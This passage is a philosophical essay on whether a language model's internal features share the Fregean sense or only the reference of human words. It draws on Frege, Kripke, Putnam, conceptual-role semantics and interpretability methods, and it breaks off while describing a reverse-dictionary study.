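# Do a language model's internal concepts share the sense of human words or only their reference?

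## Sense, reference and the internal states of a language model

In the philosophy of language, the reference of an expression is what it picks out, and its sense is the way it presents that thing. "The capital of France" and "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands" both pick out Paris, but they present it differently. The philosopher Gottlob Frege introduced the distinction in "On Sense and Reference" (1892) to explain how a true identity statement can be informative. Philosophers have argued about it ever since, and people who build AI systems now encounter it too. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) introduces Frege's example near the start of its chapter on the philosophy of meaning.

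A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that predicts text. It computes long lists of numbers, and researchers have found patterns in these lists that vary with recognisable subject matter. One pattern grows stronger when a text concerns Paris, another when it concerns the colour red, and another when somebody in it is afraid. Researchers name these patterns "Paris", "red" and "fear". Does a pattern share the sense of the word it is named after, only its reference, or neither? The answer depends largely on what a sense is, and Frege's reasons for believing in senses are the best guide to that.

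### Frege's puzzle

Hesperus is an old name for the bright object in the western sky after sunset, and Phosphorus for the bright object in the east before sunrise. Both are the planet Venus. Anyone who has the name "Hesperus" knows, without looking at the sky, that Hesperus is Hesperus. But somebody had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus, and, as the philosopher Quine (1951) stressed in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, this took astronomical observation, not just reflection on the names.

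A name must contribute something to a sentence besides the thing it names. If it contributed only that thing, "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would have the same ingredients in the same order (Venus, identity, Venus) and should convey the same information, but they don't.

Frege had tried another solution in 1879, in his book *Begriffsschrift*. He took an identity sentence to be about the names themselves, so "Hesperus is Phosphorus" meant that these two names stand for one thing. Jeff Speaks (2005) explains in *Frege's theory of sense* why Frege abandoned this view. Convention determines which object a name stands for, so on this view the sentence would be about how people talk, but the astronomer who first established it had learned something about the sky.

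In the 1892 paper Frege attributed the difference to sense, which he said contains the "mode of presentation" of the thing. In his example, the lines *a*, *b* and *c* join each corner of a triangle to the midpoint of the opposite side, and all three cross at a single point. "The intersection of *a* and *b*" and "the intersection of *b* and *c*" therefore refer to the same point, but each identifies it by a different pair of lines, and it takes a proof to show that the point is the same.

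Frege held that sense determines reference, so two expressions with the same sense cannot refer to different things. But expressions with different senses can refer to the same thing, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus. In notes on the 1892 paper, available in part as *Passages from "Comments on 'Über Sinn und Bedeutung'"*, he also wrote that a name relates to an object "via a sense, and only via a sense". An expression can have a sense without referring to anything. "The least rapidly convergent series" is intelligible, but mathematicians can prove that there is no such series, since for any convergent series they can construct another that converges more slowly.

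### Opaque contexts

Reports of what people believe gave Frege further evidence. If two names stand for the same thing, it should normally be safe to swap one for the other. Istanbul is Constantinople, and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* writes the rule out as a schema: from *t*₁ = *t*₂ and φ(*t*₁), infer φ(*t*₂), where φ is any sentence containing the name. The article then applies it to Lois Lane, in the Superman stories, who has no idea that Superman is her colleague Clark Kent:

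- Superman is Clark Kent.
- Lois believes that Superman can fly.
- So Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly.

The premises are true, but the conclusion looks false. Philosophers call a place in a sentence an opaque context if swapping co-referring expressions there can change the sentence's truth value, as it seems to here. Lois's ignorance of the identity explains why she would not draw the conclusion herself, but it doesn't explain why the inference seems to fail when we make it, since we know the identity.

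The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* presents Frege's view that a name shifts its reference inside a belief report. After "believes that", the word "Superman" refers to its own ordinary sense, which is one of Lois's ways of representing the man. "Clark Kent" refers there to a different sense, so the two names do not co-refer, and the rule that co-referring names can be substituted for each other is not violated. Critics find it odd that a name's reference should depend on the verb in front of it. However, a follower of Frege can give up the shift and say only that "believes" is sensitive to senses as well as to references.

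Some substitutions fail because the truth of the sentence depends on the word itself rather than its sense. It is true that "Istanbul" has eight letters, but the sentence becomes false if we replace "Istanbul" with "Constantinople", which has fourteen. Similarly, the painter Giorgione was called "Giorgione" because of his size (the name means roughly "big George"), but that isn't why he was called "Barbarelli", his other name. Both examples go back to Quine. A language model receives text as strings of characters cut into pieces, so it may treat two names for one thing differently only because the names look different.

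### When two senses differ

Using the notion of sense requires a way to tell senses apart. Frege's test, as usually stated, is that two sentences differ in sense if someone who understands both could rationally accept one without accepting the other. We will call this the criterion of difference.

Speaks, in *Individuating Fregean sense* (2013), spells out what sort of person "someone" has to be. A reader with no German may well wonder whether two German sentences agree in truth value, and that tells us nothing about their senses. Nor do the doubts of somebody who is drunk or very tired. So the test calls for a subject who understands both sentences and is rational and reflective about them, whom Speaks calls "ideal" for short. In symbols, *S*₁ and *S*₂ differ in sense if

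∃*x* (*x* is ideal, and *x* is unsure whether *S*₁ and *S*₂ have the same truth value).

Lois understands both "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly", and she accepts the first and rejects the second without any error in reasoning. The two sentences therefore differ in sense, and since they differ only in the names, the names differ in sense too.

It is riskier to run the test backwards and conclude that two sentences share a sense because no ideal subject could doubt that they agree in truth value. Any two truths so obvious that anyone who understands them sees at once that they are true would then have the same sense, however different their topics. Speaks goes on to argue that the criterion decides much less than its supporters suppose. The criterion also compares two sentences as one person understands them, so it doesn't cover the question of whether a word as people use it shares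 a sense with something inside a machine.

### Tone and private ideas

Words can differ in tone without differing in sense. "Steed" and "nag" have connotations that "horse" lacks, but for Frege all three express the same thought. "He was poor but honest" hints at a contrast that "he was poor and honest" does not, but a listener who sees no contrast between poverty and honesty cannot call the first sentence false for that reason. Speaks's lecture notes draw from Frege's examples the working rule that whatever could never affect the truth of a sentence belongs to tone. In *On Concept and Object* (1892), Frege allowed that perhaps no two people take a word in quite the same way, but he insisted that different expressions often have something in common, which he called their sense.

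Sense is also distinct from what Frege called an idea, the private image or feeling that a word stirs up in one person. He illustrated the difference with someone looking at the Moon through a telescope. The Moon is the reference. The image inside the telescope is like the sense, since it depends on where the telescope stands, but several observers can use it. The image on each observer's retina is like the idea, since only that observer has it.

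Frege argued that senses must be public, and so can't be ideas in someone's mind. If the thought that a theorem expresses were an idea, each mathematician would have a private theorem. Two mathematicians who seemed to disagree would not be contradicting each other, since each would be talking about something in their own consciousness, and there would be no shared science. Requiring senses to be public makes it hard to include the felt quality of fear or the look of red in the sense of a word, which is one reason colour and emotion words are harder cases than "Paris".

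### Predicates, and two meanings of "concept"

A name refers to a single object, but a predicate such as "is red" or "has a heart" can be true of many things or of none. A predicate's extension, in Quine's terminology, is the class of things it is true of. In his now-standard example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning. Suppose the two predicates are coextensive, meaning true of exactly the same creatures. A student could still accept that trout have hearts and have no opinion about whether they have kidneys, so the predicates differ in sense by the criterion of difference.

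Claims about necessity can also distinguish predicates that apply to the same things. Philosophers sometimes call creatures with hearts "cordates" and creatures with kidneys "renates". It is necessary that all cordates are cordates, but not that all cordates are renates, since evolution might have produced an animal with a heart but no kidneys. Frege had noted in the *Comments* that exchanging coextensive predicates in an ordinary sentence changes the thought but not the truth value.

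Frege's use of "concept" can mislead here because it differs from that of psychologists and AI researchers. He wrote, "A concept is the reference of a predicate." He knew that others used the word for something psychological, but he chose to keep to the logical use. In his terms, the concept *red* is what "is red" stands for. Like the planet Venus, it is something language is about, not something in a person's head. Psychologists and AI researchers use "concept" for something in a mind or a model, a means of sorting and thinking about things. Questions about a model's internal concepts use the word their way.

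Confusing the two uses of "concept" produces bad arguments. Frege held that, for the purposes of logic, concepts differ only if their extensions do, so it does little harm to treat a predicate's reference as the things it is true of. If "concept" had the psychologist's meaning here, Frege's claim would imply that anyone who thinks of an animal as having a heart thereby thinks of it as having a kidney, which is false. Frege also warned readers against pairing sense with concept and reference with object, because predicates and names each have both a sense and a reference.

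### What researchers find inside a model

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, takes "the cat sat on the mat" as his example: six tokens, if each word counts as one. The model's basic job is to estimate how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is then a product of these estimates:

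P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) = P(*x*₁) · P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) · … · P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁).

The model computes an estimate by first converting each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a high-dimensional space. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position using the vectors at other positions, so the result reflects the context. In Schüle's example, "play" gets one vector in "the children play" and a different one in "theatrical play". An internal state, written **h**, is the vector of activations at a given layer and token position.

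Researchers describe a model's internal states in terms of features, which are components of those states that they associate with some property or concept. A feature is usually a direction **v** in the space of states, and the dot product **v** · **h** measures how strongly the feature is present in a state **h**. Researchers commonly investigate features in three ways.

A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a model's internal states. For example, researchers collect the model's states **h** for sentences about frightened people and sentences about calm people, then fit weights **w** and a constant *b* so that **w** · **h** + *b* is positive for the first group and negative for the second. They then test the probe on new sentences. If it succeeds, the states contain information about fear, but the model may not use that information.

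Activation patching tests whether a model uses what its internal states carry. An experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is" and again on "The capital of Italy is", then copies the internal state at "France" from the first run into the position of "Italy" in the second. If the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied state carried something the answer depends on.

In steering, the experimenter adds a direction **v** to the internal state **h**, replacing **h** with **h** + α**v**, where α sets the strength, and observes how the output changes. If **v** is labelled "fear", the experimenter checks whether the text becomes fearful.

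None of these methods separates sense from reference on its own. Suppose researchers train a probe on the names of animals, labeling each animal by whether it has a heart. If every animal with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa, the labels for "has a kidney" would be the same. The same training would then produce the same probe, and the researchers would have to choose whether to call it a heart probe or a kidney probe.

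### What exactly is the question?

Researchers in this area use a word such as "fear" for three different things, which are easy to confuse. The first is the word's public sense, which competent speakers grasp. The second is the model's use of the word, meaning the sentences in which it produces "fear" and what it produces next. The third is the internal state or direction that researchers have labelled "fear".

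A model might use a word correctly even if no single internal direction corresponds to it. A direction labelled "fear" might respond to the vocabulary of horror films but miss a character whose dread the text only implies. The label is a word from the researchers' language, and attaching it to a direction does not give the direction the word's public sense. On Frege's view, a sense is not part of any individual mind, so a state inside a particular model is not a sense either. But a state could present a thing in the same way the word does, and this is what sharing a sense has to mean here.

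A proper name may have a family of human senses rather than a single one for a model to match. Frege admitted in a footnote that one speaker might take "Aristotle" to mean the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander, while another might take it to mean the teacher of Alexander who came from Stagira. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such variation as a serious problem for his account of belief reports, because "many people believe that Bob Smith will solve the problem" can be true even though each of them thinks of Smith differently.

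With those cautions in place, there are four possible answers. The table applies them to an internal state labelled "Paris".

| Answer | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Shared sense and reference | The state picks out the city and presents it as the word does. |
| Reference only | The state picks out the city but presents it in some other way. |
| Sense only | The state has the connections with other states that give "Paris" its sense, but does not pick out the city. |
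| Neither | The state does not pick out the city, and does not present it as the word does. |

Frege's principles make it hard to maintain that a model's concepts share only the sense of human words. If sense determines reference and the word "Paris" refers to a city, then whatever has the same sense refers to that city too. Someone who holds the sense-only view must therefore either mean something weaker by "sense", such as a place in a network of related words, or accept that reference depends partly on things outside the sense, such as contact with the city. Schüle concludes that a model's representations may have sense without reference, but acknowledges that they are not exactly what Frege had in mind.

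"Reference only" means that a model's internal state shares the reference of a human word but lacks its human sense. The state may still have a different sense of its own. If a name refers to its object only through some sense, a state that refers to Paris must present Paris somehow. "Neither" covers both a state with no meaning and a state whose meaning researchers have misdescribed. The answer need not be the same for every word. A person could reasonably hold that a model shares the sense of "seven", only the reference of "Paris", and neither for "fear".

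### Distinguishing presentations and matching them

A model might distinguish two presentations of the same referent without distinguishing them the way people do. It distinguishes them if "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" lead it to different inferences, beyond whatever follows from the difference in spelling. Its presentation matches the human one if what sets "Hesperus" apart inside the model is also what sets it apart for people, namely its connection with the evening sky. Experiments with pairs of co-referring names most directly test whether the model distinguishes the presentations, so a positive result does not by itself show a match.

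Two people can each have two senses for the same object with no sense in common. A clerk who has never heard of Venus might know it only from two cards in an old library catalogue, numbered 17 and 32, each listing shelfmarks for books about the object. He can rationally wonder whether the two cards concern the same thing. By the criterion of difference, "17 is large" and "32 is large" therefore differ in sense for him, just as the sentences with "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" do for an early astronomer. But neither of the clerk's senses has anything to do with mornings or evenings, so he shares neither with the astronomer.

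A model's failure to distinguish two names for the same object is more informative. If a model treated "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" as interchangeable everywhere, even after "the ancient astronomer believed that", it could share the human sense of at most one of the names, because the two names have different senses for people.

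## The view that models share reference but not sense

The "reference only" answer holds that a model's internal concepts share the reference of human words but not their sense. Nearly all the published argument is about the claim that they share reference. It draws on externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on history, environment and community. Philosophers developed externalism in the 1970s with human speakers in mind, and several have since applied it to AI systems.

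### Names and their histories

An older theory held that names refer by way of descriptions. The philosopher Koch's summary of it in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* is roughly that competent users associate a name with some description, and the name refers to the one object that the description fits, or fits best. "Aristotle" might refer to Aristotle because speakers think of him as the teacher of Alexander.

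Saul Kripke argued that this view is wrong about ordinary cases. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2024) gives an example in his style. Luke, who is taking a logic class and has never heard of Peano, reads a single sentence saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel actually proved it, so the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Yet when Luke texts a friend that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, he says something false about Peano. If the name referred to whoever fitted Luke's description, he would have said something true about Gödel.

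On Kripke's alternative, somebody first fixes what a name refers to, as parents do when they name a baby. Other people learn the name and pass it on, and a later speaker refers to that person because a chain of these exchanges leads back to him. Someone who overhears talk of Richard Feynman in a market can refer to Feynman without being able to tell him from any other physicist. Kripke requires a person joining the chain to intend to use the name with the same reference as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and decides to call a pet aardvark "Napoleon" does not meet this condition.

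Luke's case is a problem for Frege's principle that sense determines reference. If Luke's conception of Peano picked out anyone, it would be Gödel, not Peano. So either the sense of "Peano" is something other than what Luke believes about the man, or sense does not determine reference. Some defenders of description theories take the first option and change the description, for instance to "the person my community calls 'Peano'".

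### Twin Earth, elms and arthritis

Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words that stand for kinds of thing. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, speakers on both planets associated the same things with the word "water", but it referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because each community used it for the stuff around them.

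Putnam also noted that many people can't tell an elm from a beech and have no beliefs that distinguish the two, yet their word "elm" still refers to elms. If such a speaker points at an elm and calls it a beech, we take the remark to be false. He explained this partly by the history of the word and partly by deference, since ordinary speakers mean by "elm" whatever the experts mean.

Tyler Burge extended this from words to thoughts. He imagined a patient who has arthritis and comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, so the patient is wrong, and he will accept a doctor's correction. Burge argued that the mistaken belief is still about arthritis, and that the patient has the same concept as the doctor, although he partly misunderstands it. In a community where doctors also used "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh, a patient exactly like him would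 have a different belief, and it would be true.

### Why training text might be enough

A common argument against reference in language models starts from their input. A model receives only strings of characters, and the shape of a string does not determine what it refers to, so the model's words cannot refer. Mandelkern and Linzen agree about shapes but deny that shapes are all a model receives. Suppose ants crossing a patch of sand happen to trace out Luke's sentence. The ants have said nothing about Peano, and Luke has, because his use of the name has a history that leads back to Peano. The strings in a model's training text have histories of that kind too. The case runs as follows:

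1. A word refers through its history in a speech community, whatever its user knows or has experienced.
2. The words in the training text have such histories.
3. A model trained on the text continues those histories when it produces the words.
4. So the model's words refer to what the same words refer to in the text.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue for the first two steps and leave the third open. They think models look closer to Luke than to the ants, since models seem to take part in conversation in ordinary ways. If belonging to a speech community requires drawing the usual inferences from a word, a model should be able to do so, because it learns connections between words best. They are less sure that models have the intention Kripke required. That intention must be very undemanding, since a child can refer without ever having thought about reference, but a model might lack even that.

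They end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, which he learns to use well. They expect most people to accept that he refers to Peano when he writes about Peano. They may be right, but we may be crediting Izzy with the required intention because he is human.

Koch tries to establish the third step without assuming that models have intentions or any other mental states. People rarely think about where they got a name when they use it, so he argues that later uses require only that the speaker not intend to depart from earlier ones. A model without intentions trivially meets that condition. But when someone first borrows a name, something has to ensure that their use will continue the old one. He argues that training does this for a model, as an intention does for a person, because developers build models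 to go on using words as the training text uses them.

He extends the argument to what he calls paradigm terms. "Water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as certain samples, so once somebody has fixed its reference, speakers can pass it along as they do a name. The same goes for "tiger" and "gold", and, on a view he adopts from other philosophers, for social terms such as "money". If he is right, much of a model's vocabulary refers to the same things as ours.

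### Is the model part of the chain?

The most direct criticism is Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, a reply to Koch. In one example, a speaker mentions Barack Obama several times but, when asked, says she had no intention of referring to anyone. We would start to doubt that she had referred to him, even though she never intended to depart from normal usage. Green concludes that speakers need a positive intention to refer, which may be implicit. He also rejects the claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training text. As far as anyone has shown, people learn words without computing statistics over a huge corpus. They also use words to apologise, to warn, and to describe a red beach ball in front of them.

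I don't think the second objection seriously weakens Koch's argument. Two people can use "Peano" for very different purposes and still refer to the same man, so Koch needs only continuity of reference, not sameness of use in general. Green considers replacing "just the same way" with "largely the same way", but sees no need to pursue this because he thinks the same conclusion can be reached more easily.

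That route uses J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, the act of uttering words as words of a particular language, in conformity with its grammar. Someone who knows no Swahili can utter "Mbwa anabweka" while treating the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. The sentence still means that the dog barks, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words carry their standard meanings, including words like "not" and "every" that nobody introduced by naming anything. But a small program that filled grammatical templates with words from a dictionary might also pass this test. If so, the fact that a system's words refer implies very little about what is going on inside it.

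Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that training connects a model to any chain of communication. Wheeler argues that the posts in a training set supply only data about which words follow which. Someone counting how often "and" occurs in a shelf of philosophy books would get the same count whether or not Kant was expressing thoughts. Unlike counting, though, training produces a system that writes about Peano, and writes what it does because people wrote about him. There is a causal connection, and the dispute is about whether it is the right kind.

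Part of Wheeler's evidence is ChatGPT's own account of how it works. This is weak evidence, especially as another quoted answer describes ChatGPT's training as preserving the causal continuity behind human reference. Wheeler nevertheless agrees that ChatGPT's outputs can be true or false, much as a thermostat can display a true temperature, because its designers set out to build something that would produce true sentences. On this view, an accidental duplicate of ChatGPT that was never trained on human writing would produce no truths. So even this critic treats the system's history as essential to the meaning of its words.

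Others do not grant that models share even the reference of human words. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that deference cannot replace the intentions that models lack, and some linguists reject externalism about meaning. Names that a model coins for new things raise a separate difficulty, because the training text contains no earlier uses from which they could inherit a reference. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, suggest that models could use such names to refer if they had beliefs, desires and intentions.

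Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds a middle position in the work of Gareth Evans. Evans thought a name belongs to a practice in which a community keeps information about whatever the name stands for. Producers deal with the thing itself, can recognise it, and add to the information. Consumers only draw on what producers have supplied, but they still fully count as using the name. For example, everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses, because it has stored the associated information but never encounters the things named.

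This explains what is odd about the models without making their words meaningless. It also means that the difference between models and people varies from word to word. A model using "Aristotle" is in the same position as a modern historian, in that neither has met him. A model using "Paris" depends on people who have been there. Evans was writing about names, but if the distinction carries over to "fear", almost every human speaker is a producer and the model is not. Grindrod has to drop one of Evans's conditions, that the speaker intend to take part in a particular practice. Evans wanted this condition for names with several bearers, and Grindrod suggests that the surrounding text might settle which bearer is meant.

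### From the output word to the internal state

The argument so far concerns the words a model outputs. A direction inside the model that researchers have labelled "Paris" does not refer to Paris merely because the word does. A typewriter can produce the word "Paris", which refers to Paris, but none of its levers refers to anything. Koch's argument can't show that the direction refers to anything, since it assumes that models have no mental states.

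Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, use the example of a neural network called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a credit score of 550. They look for an externalist explanation of why the number concerns her creditworthiness, starting from the system's causal history. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its outputs came close to the scores that human assessors had given. Lucie also points to a neuron in the middle of the network, whose first output is 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank insists that it means nothing by itself.

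Mandelkern and Linzen report that Cappelen and Dever consider the standard externalist theories too closely tied to human beings. Cappelen and Dever propose removing whatever is peculiar to human communication from these theories and applying what remains. That might work for internal states, but there is less to base such a theory on, because people don't pass activation vectors to one another as they do names.

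In 2021, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that a system's states represent whatever the system needs information about to do its job. On his account, a medical chatbot's job is to work out what is wrong with the user, so it needs states that carry information about rashes. GPT-3, an early large language model, only had to continue a text, so it needed information about the word "rash" but not about rashes. It could answer many trivia questions, but Butlin thought it might do so by storing which sentences are common. If he was right, a state labelled "rash" in a model that only continues text refers at most to a word, and so shares neither the reference nor the sense of "rash".

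He thought a chatbot could get our concepts from us. He distinguished merely having a concept with the same reference as someone else's from having acquired it from them through language, and considered three accounts of how the second happens:

- **Deference.** The chatbot changes how it uses a word when experts or users correct it, as Burge's patient would.
- **A shared tradition.** The chatbot treats its concept and the public word as automatically standing for the same thing, and so joins everyone else who does the same.
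- **Tracking through testimony.** The chatbot has an internal symbol that becomes active when users report headaches. The symbol goes along with headaches fairly reliably, as a scientist's reading goes along with a quantity that only an instrument can detect.

He argued that all three would work for a machine that never had a headache. They also concern the concept behind the word, so they are more useful here than arguments about output.

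Grindrod agrees that training on next-word prediction alone does not give a model's states this sort of content. A model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing would presumably learn to predict it just as well. Some philosophers reply that later training, in which people reward true answers, gives the model a task that involves the world. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal stage would make the difference between having meaning and having none. This objection is weaker when the stage is less marginal, for instance when developers train a model at length on tasks it can fail by getting facts about the world wrong. Grindrod also notes that Butlin has since changed his position.

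On Grindrod's account, the model's word "Paris" refers to Paris, but the internal state that produces it may refer to nothing. Evidence that the output refers is therefore not yet evidence about the model's internal concepts.

### What "but not sense" adds

Suppose the reference does reach the internal state. It still takes another premise to get to the view in question:

1. The state refers to Paris.
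2. It presents Paris in a way that matches none of the senses that "Paris" has for competent speakers.
3. So it shares the reference of "Paris" but not its sense.

Externalist arguments support the first premise at most. Kripke, Putnam and Burge showed that people can refer to the same thing even when they understand it very differently. It doesn't follow that a given model's understanding differs greatly from ours, or that any such difference is a difference in sense.

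A biographer of Peano knows much about him that Luke doesn't. If the two still share the sense of "Peano", then a model could also share the sense while having very different information from ours. If they don't, then people often share only reference with each other, and sharing only reference doesn't set models apart. The second premise distinguishes models from people only if it places models outside the whole range of human senses for a word.

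The obvious reason to think that models share the reference of human words but not their sense is that a model trained on text has never perceived anything. This reason is weak for many names, since people today understand "Peano" without having met him, and many know Paris only from books. It is stronger for words like "red" or "fear", if seeing red or being afraid contributes to the sense of the word.

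Few of these authors go on to deny that models share the sense of human words. Mandelkern and Linzen make claims only about reference, as does Koch. Green comes closer, holding that a model without perception cannot grasp a description of something as red in anything like the way a sighted person can, but he makes no general claim about sense. Wheeler comes closest, in his account of names. He holds that English names work as Kripke described, while ChatGPT treats names as something like very detailed descriptions. This difference in how a name picks out its bearer is close to a difference in mode of presentation, though Wheeler does not put it in those terms.

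Butlin's account counts against this view. He distinguished a concept's reference from the information a thinker associates with it, and both from its cognitive significance, which differs between "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" for someone who doesn't know they are the same planet. A chatbot's information about headaches would be strange, because it would come from text and not from feeling pain. But he argued that people who share a concept through a shared word normally share its cognitive significance too, because a listener doesn't have to work out which thing the speaker means. If chatbots can share concepts this way, they would get something like the sense along with the reference. That sense would be thin, however, since Luke would share it with the biographer.

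The "reference only" view would be most plausible for a state that responds in the same way to several expressions. For example, a direction might be equally active for "Paris", "the French capital" and the city's name in Russian, and have the same effects on the output each time. Each expression's history leads to the same city, so the state might inherit that reference from any of them. But it could not have the senses of both "Paris" and "the French capital", for the same reason that a model that treats "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" as interchangeable cannot share the senses of both names.

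## The view that models share sense through relations among words

Anyone who understands "postage stamp" knows that people buy stamps and stick them on letters to pay for delivery. If connections like these give the word much of its sense, a model could learn that part of the sense from text without ever encountering a stamp. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) give the main statement of this view in *Meaning without reference in large language models*.

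### Meaning from conceptual role

The view is based on conceptual role semantics, a theory that Gilbert Harman, Ned Block and other philosophers developed for human thought. It holds that a concept's meaning comes from its role in inference, categorisation and action. Piantadosi and Hill borrow Block's example of the equation *f* = *m* · *a*, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people who use the equation can't say what mass ultimately is, but they can work out that a cart with twice the mass needs twice the force for the same acceleration. Their understanding of the three concepts consists largely of such inferences.

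Piantadosi and Hill's main everyday example is the postage stamp. No physical feature of ordinary stamps seems essential, since a country could make its stamps of clear glass or print one larger than a house for enormous parcels, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these possibilities, so they conclude that the things a word refers to can't determine the concept. They think its relations to payment, letters and delivery do. These relations also explain how the concept keeps up with changes in related concepts. When credit cards became a way of paying, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

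Differences in conceptual role account for many of the distinctions that Frege introduced senses to explain. For example, people can infer that it is evening from "Hesperus is visible" but not from "Phosphorus is visible". If sense is conceptual role, a model's state labelled "Paris" shares the word's sense when its relations to the model's other states match the concept's relations in people's thinking. How close the match must be is a further problem, since no two people draw exactly the same inferences.

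Piantadosi and Hill claim only that models capture important aspects of human meaning. They treat reference as one aspect of a concept's role that matters for some concepts but not others. The concept "water" already had a role before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and the discovery enriched that concept. They expect that giving models cameras or bodies would enrich the models' concepts in the same way. They also argue that nobody can establish what a model's internal states mean from its architecture, training text or training objective alone, because these may not show how those states relate to one another.

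### From conceptual roles to vectors

Piantadosi and Hill argue that text contains enough information about conceptual roles because human conceptual roles generated it. Physicists can build a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements because gravity produces those movements, and a model might similarly recover patterns of thought from what people wrote. They also draw an analogy with dynamical systems, where mathematicians can sometimes reconstruct the behaviour of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one. For example, they can calculate a pendulum's speed from a record of its position over time. The analogy shows that a very incomplete record can contain more information than it seems to, but it doesn't prove that text preserves conceptual roles.

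Linguists had a related idea long before large language models. According to the distributional hypothesis, which Zellig Harris proposed in the 1950s, words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Distributional semantics turns this into a method by computing a vector for each word from the contexts in which it occurs. Westera and Boleda (2019), in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, illustrate it with the sentence "The red cat is chasing a mouse". A program called Skip-Gram starts from "cat" and adjusts its vectors so that neighbours such as "red" and "chasing" come out as more likely than random words such as "democracy". In simplified form, it fits a vector **v** for the word and a vector **u** for each possible neighbour so that

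P(neighbour | word) ∝ exp(**v** · **u**).

If "kitten" appeared near exactly the same words as "cat", with the same frequencies, the best vector for one would also be the best for the other. The more their contexts differ, the more their vectors must differ. Large language models are trained differently, but they too must represent words as vectors that help predict text, so words with similar uses tend to get similar vectors.

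These vectors resemble senses more than references because they depend on how people write about a thing. Texts mention Hesperus in connection with the evening and Phosphorus in connection with the dawn, so the names get different vectors despite referring to the same planet. "Odysseus" gets a vector just as "Napoleon" does, even if Odysseus never existed. Schüle adds that the vectors of a sentence's words determine the sentence's vector, just as Frege held that the senses of the words determine the sense of the sentence. The vectors are also public, because anyone with access to the model can inspect them.

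However, vectors do not group words as senses do. "Steed" and "horse" have the same sense for Frege and differ only in tone, but they get different vectors because they occur in different kinds of text. "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" get similar vectors because they occur in nearly the same contexts, but they refer to different days and so must differ in sense. Similar vectors are therefore not enough for sameness of sense, even on the conceptual role view. The model's states must also support the right inferences, for example that the day after Tuesday is Wednesday.

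*Compositional Distributional Semantics with Compact Closed Categories and Frobenius Algebras* (2015) finds a form of the distributional idea in Frege, who warned against asking for the meaning of a word in isolation. But he told readers to look at the word in the context of a proposition, which differs from looking at the words that usually occur near it.

### Internalism does not by itself credit models with meaning

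Conceptual role semantics is usually a form of internalism, the view that a word's meaning depends on what is in the mind of the person using it. Even so, Baggio and Murphy show in *On the referential capacity of language models* that an internalist need not accept that models have meaning without contact with the world. They are replying to Mandelkern and Linzen's argument from the histories of words.

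Baggio and Murphy accept that such histories may work for names but think they suit only a narrow class of words. The history of "democracy" or "love" leads back to concepts people use to organise what they know and feel, not to an object. "Here" requires a speaker with a location, and a language model's location is unclear. On their own account, words work like instructions to the brain's systems for thought, planning and reasoning. Luke's message about Peano is false according to our internal models of the world, and we take it to be about Peano because we assume Luke meant to refer to him.

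They then deny that current models can have meaning in this internal way, because the models lack the cognitive systems to give meaning to a wide enough range of expressions. They accept only that a model's text can be *about* electrons, because it has the same subject it would have if a person had written it.

Internalism thus places the source of meaning inside the speaker but leaves open what has to be there. Piantadosi and Hill think that the right relations among internal states account for much of meaning, while Baggio and Murphy require something much closer to a human mind. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) says both pairs believe that models have "inferential" but not "referential" semantics. This classification fits Piantadosi and Hill better than Baggio and Murphy.

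### The reverse-dictionary study

If Piantadosi and Hill are right, a model's internal states should be related to one another roughly as human concepts are. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for such relations in 67 open-source models trained only to predict text. Its most detailed analyses use Llama 3 70B.

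Their task was a reverse dictionary, in which the model has to supply the word for a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". The prompt contained example descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and then a new description followed by an arrow alone. The descriptions came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects, with a fifth of the objects reserved for the examples. Llama 3 70B gave the expected word or a listed synonym 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24.

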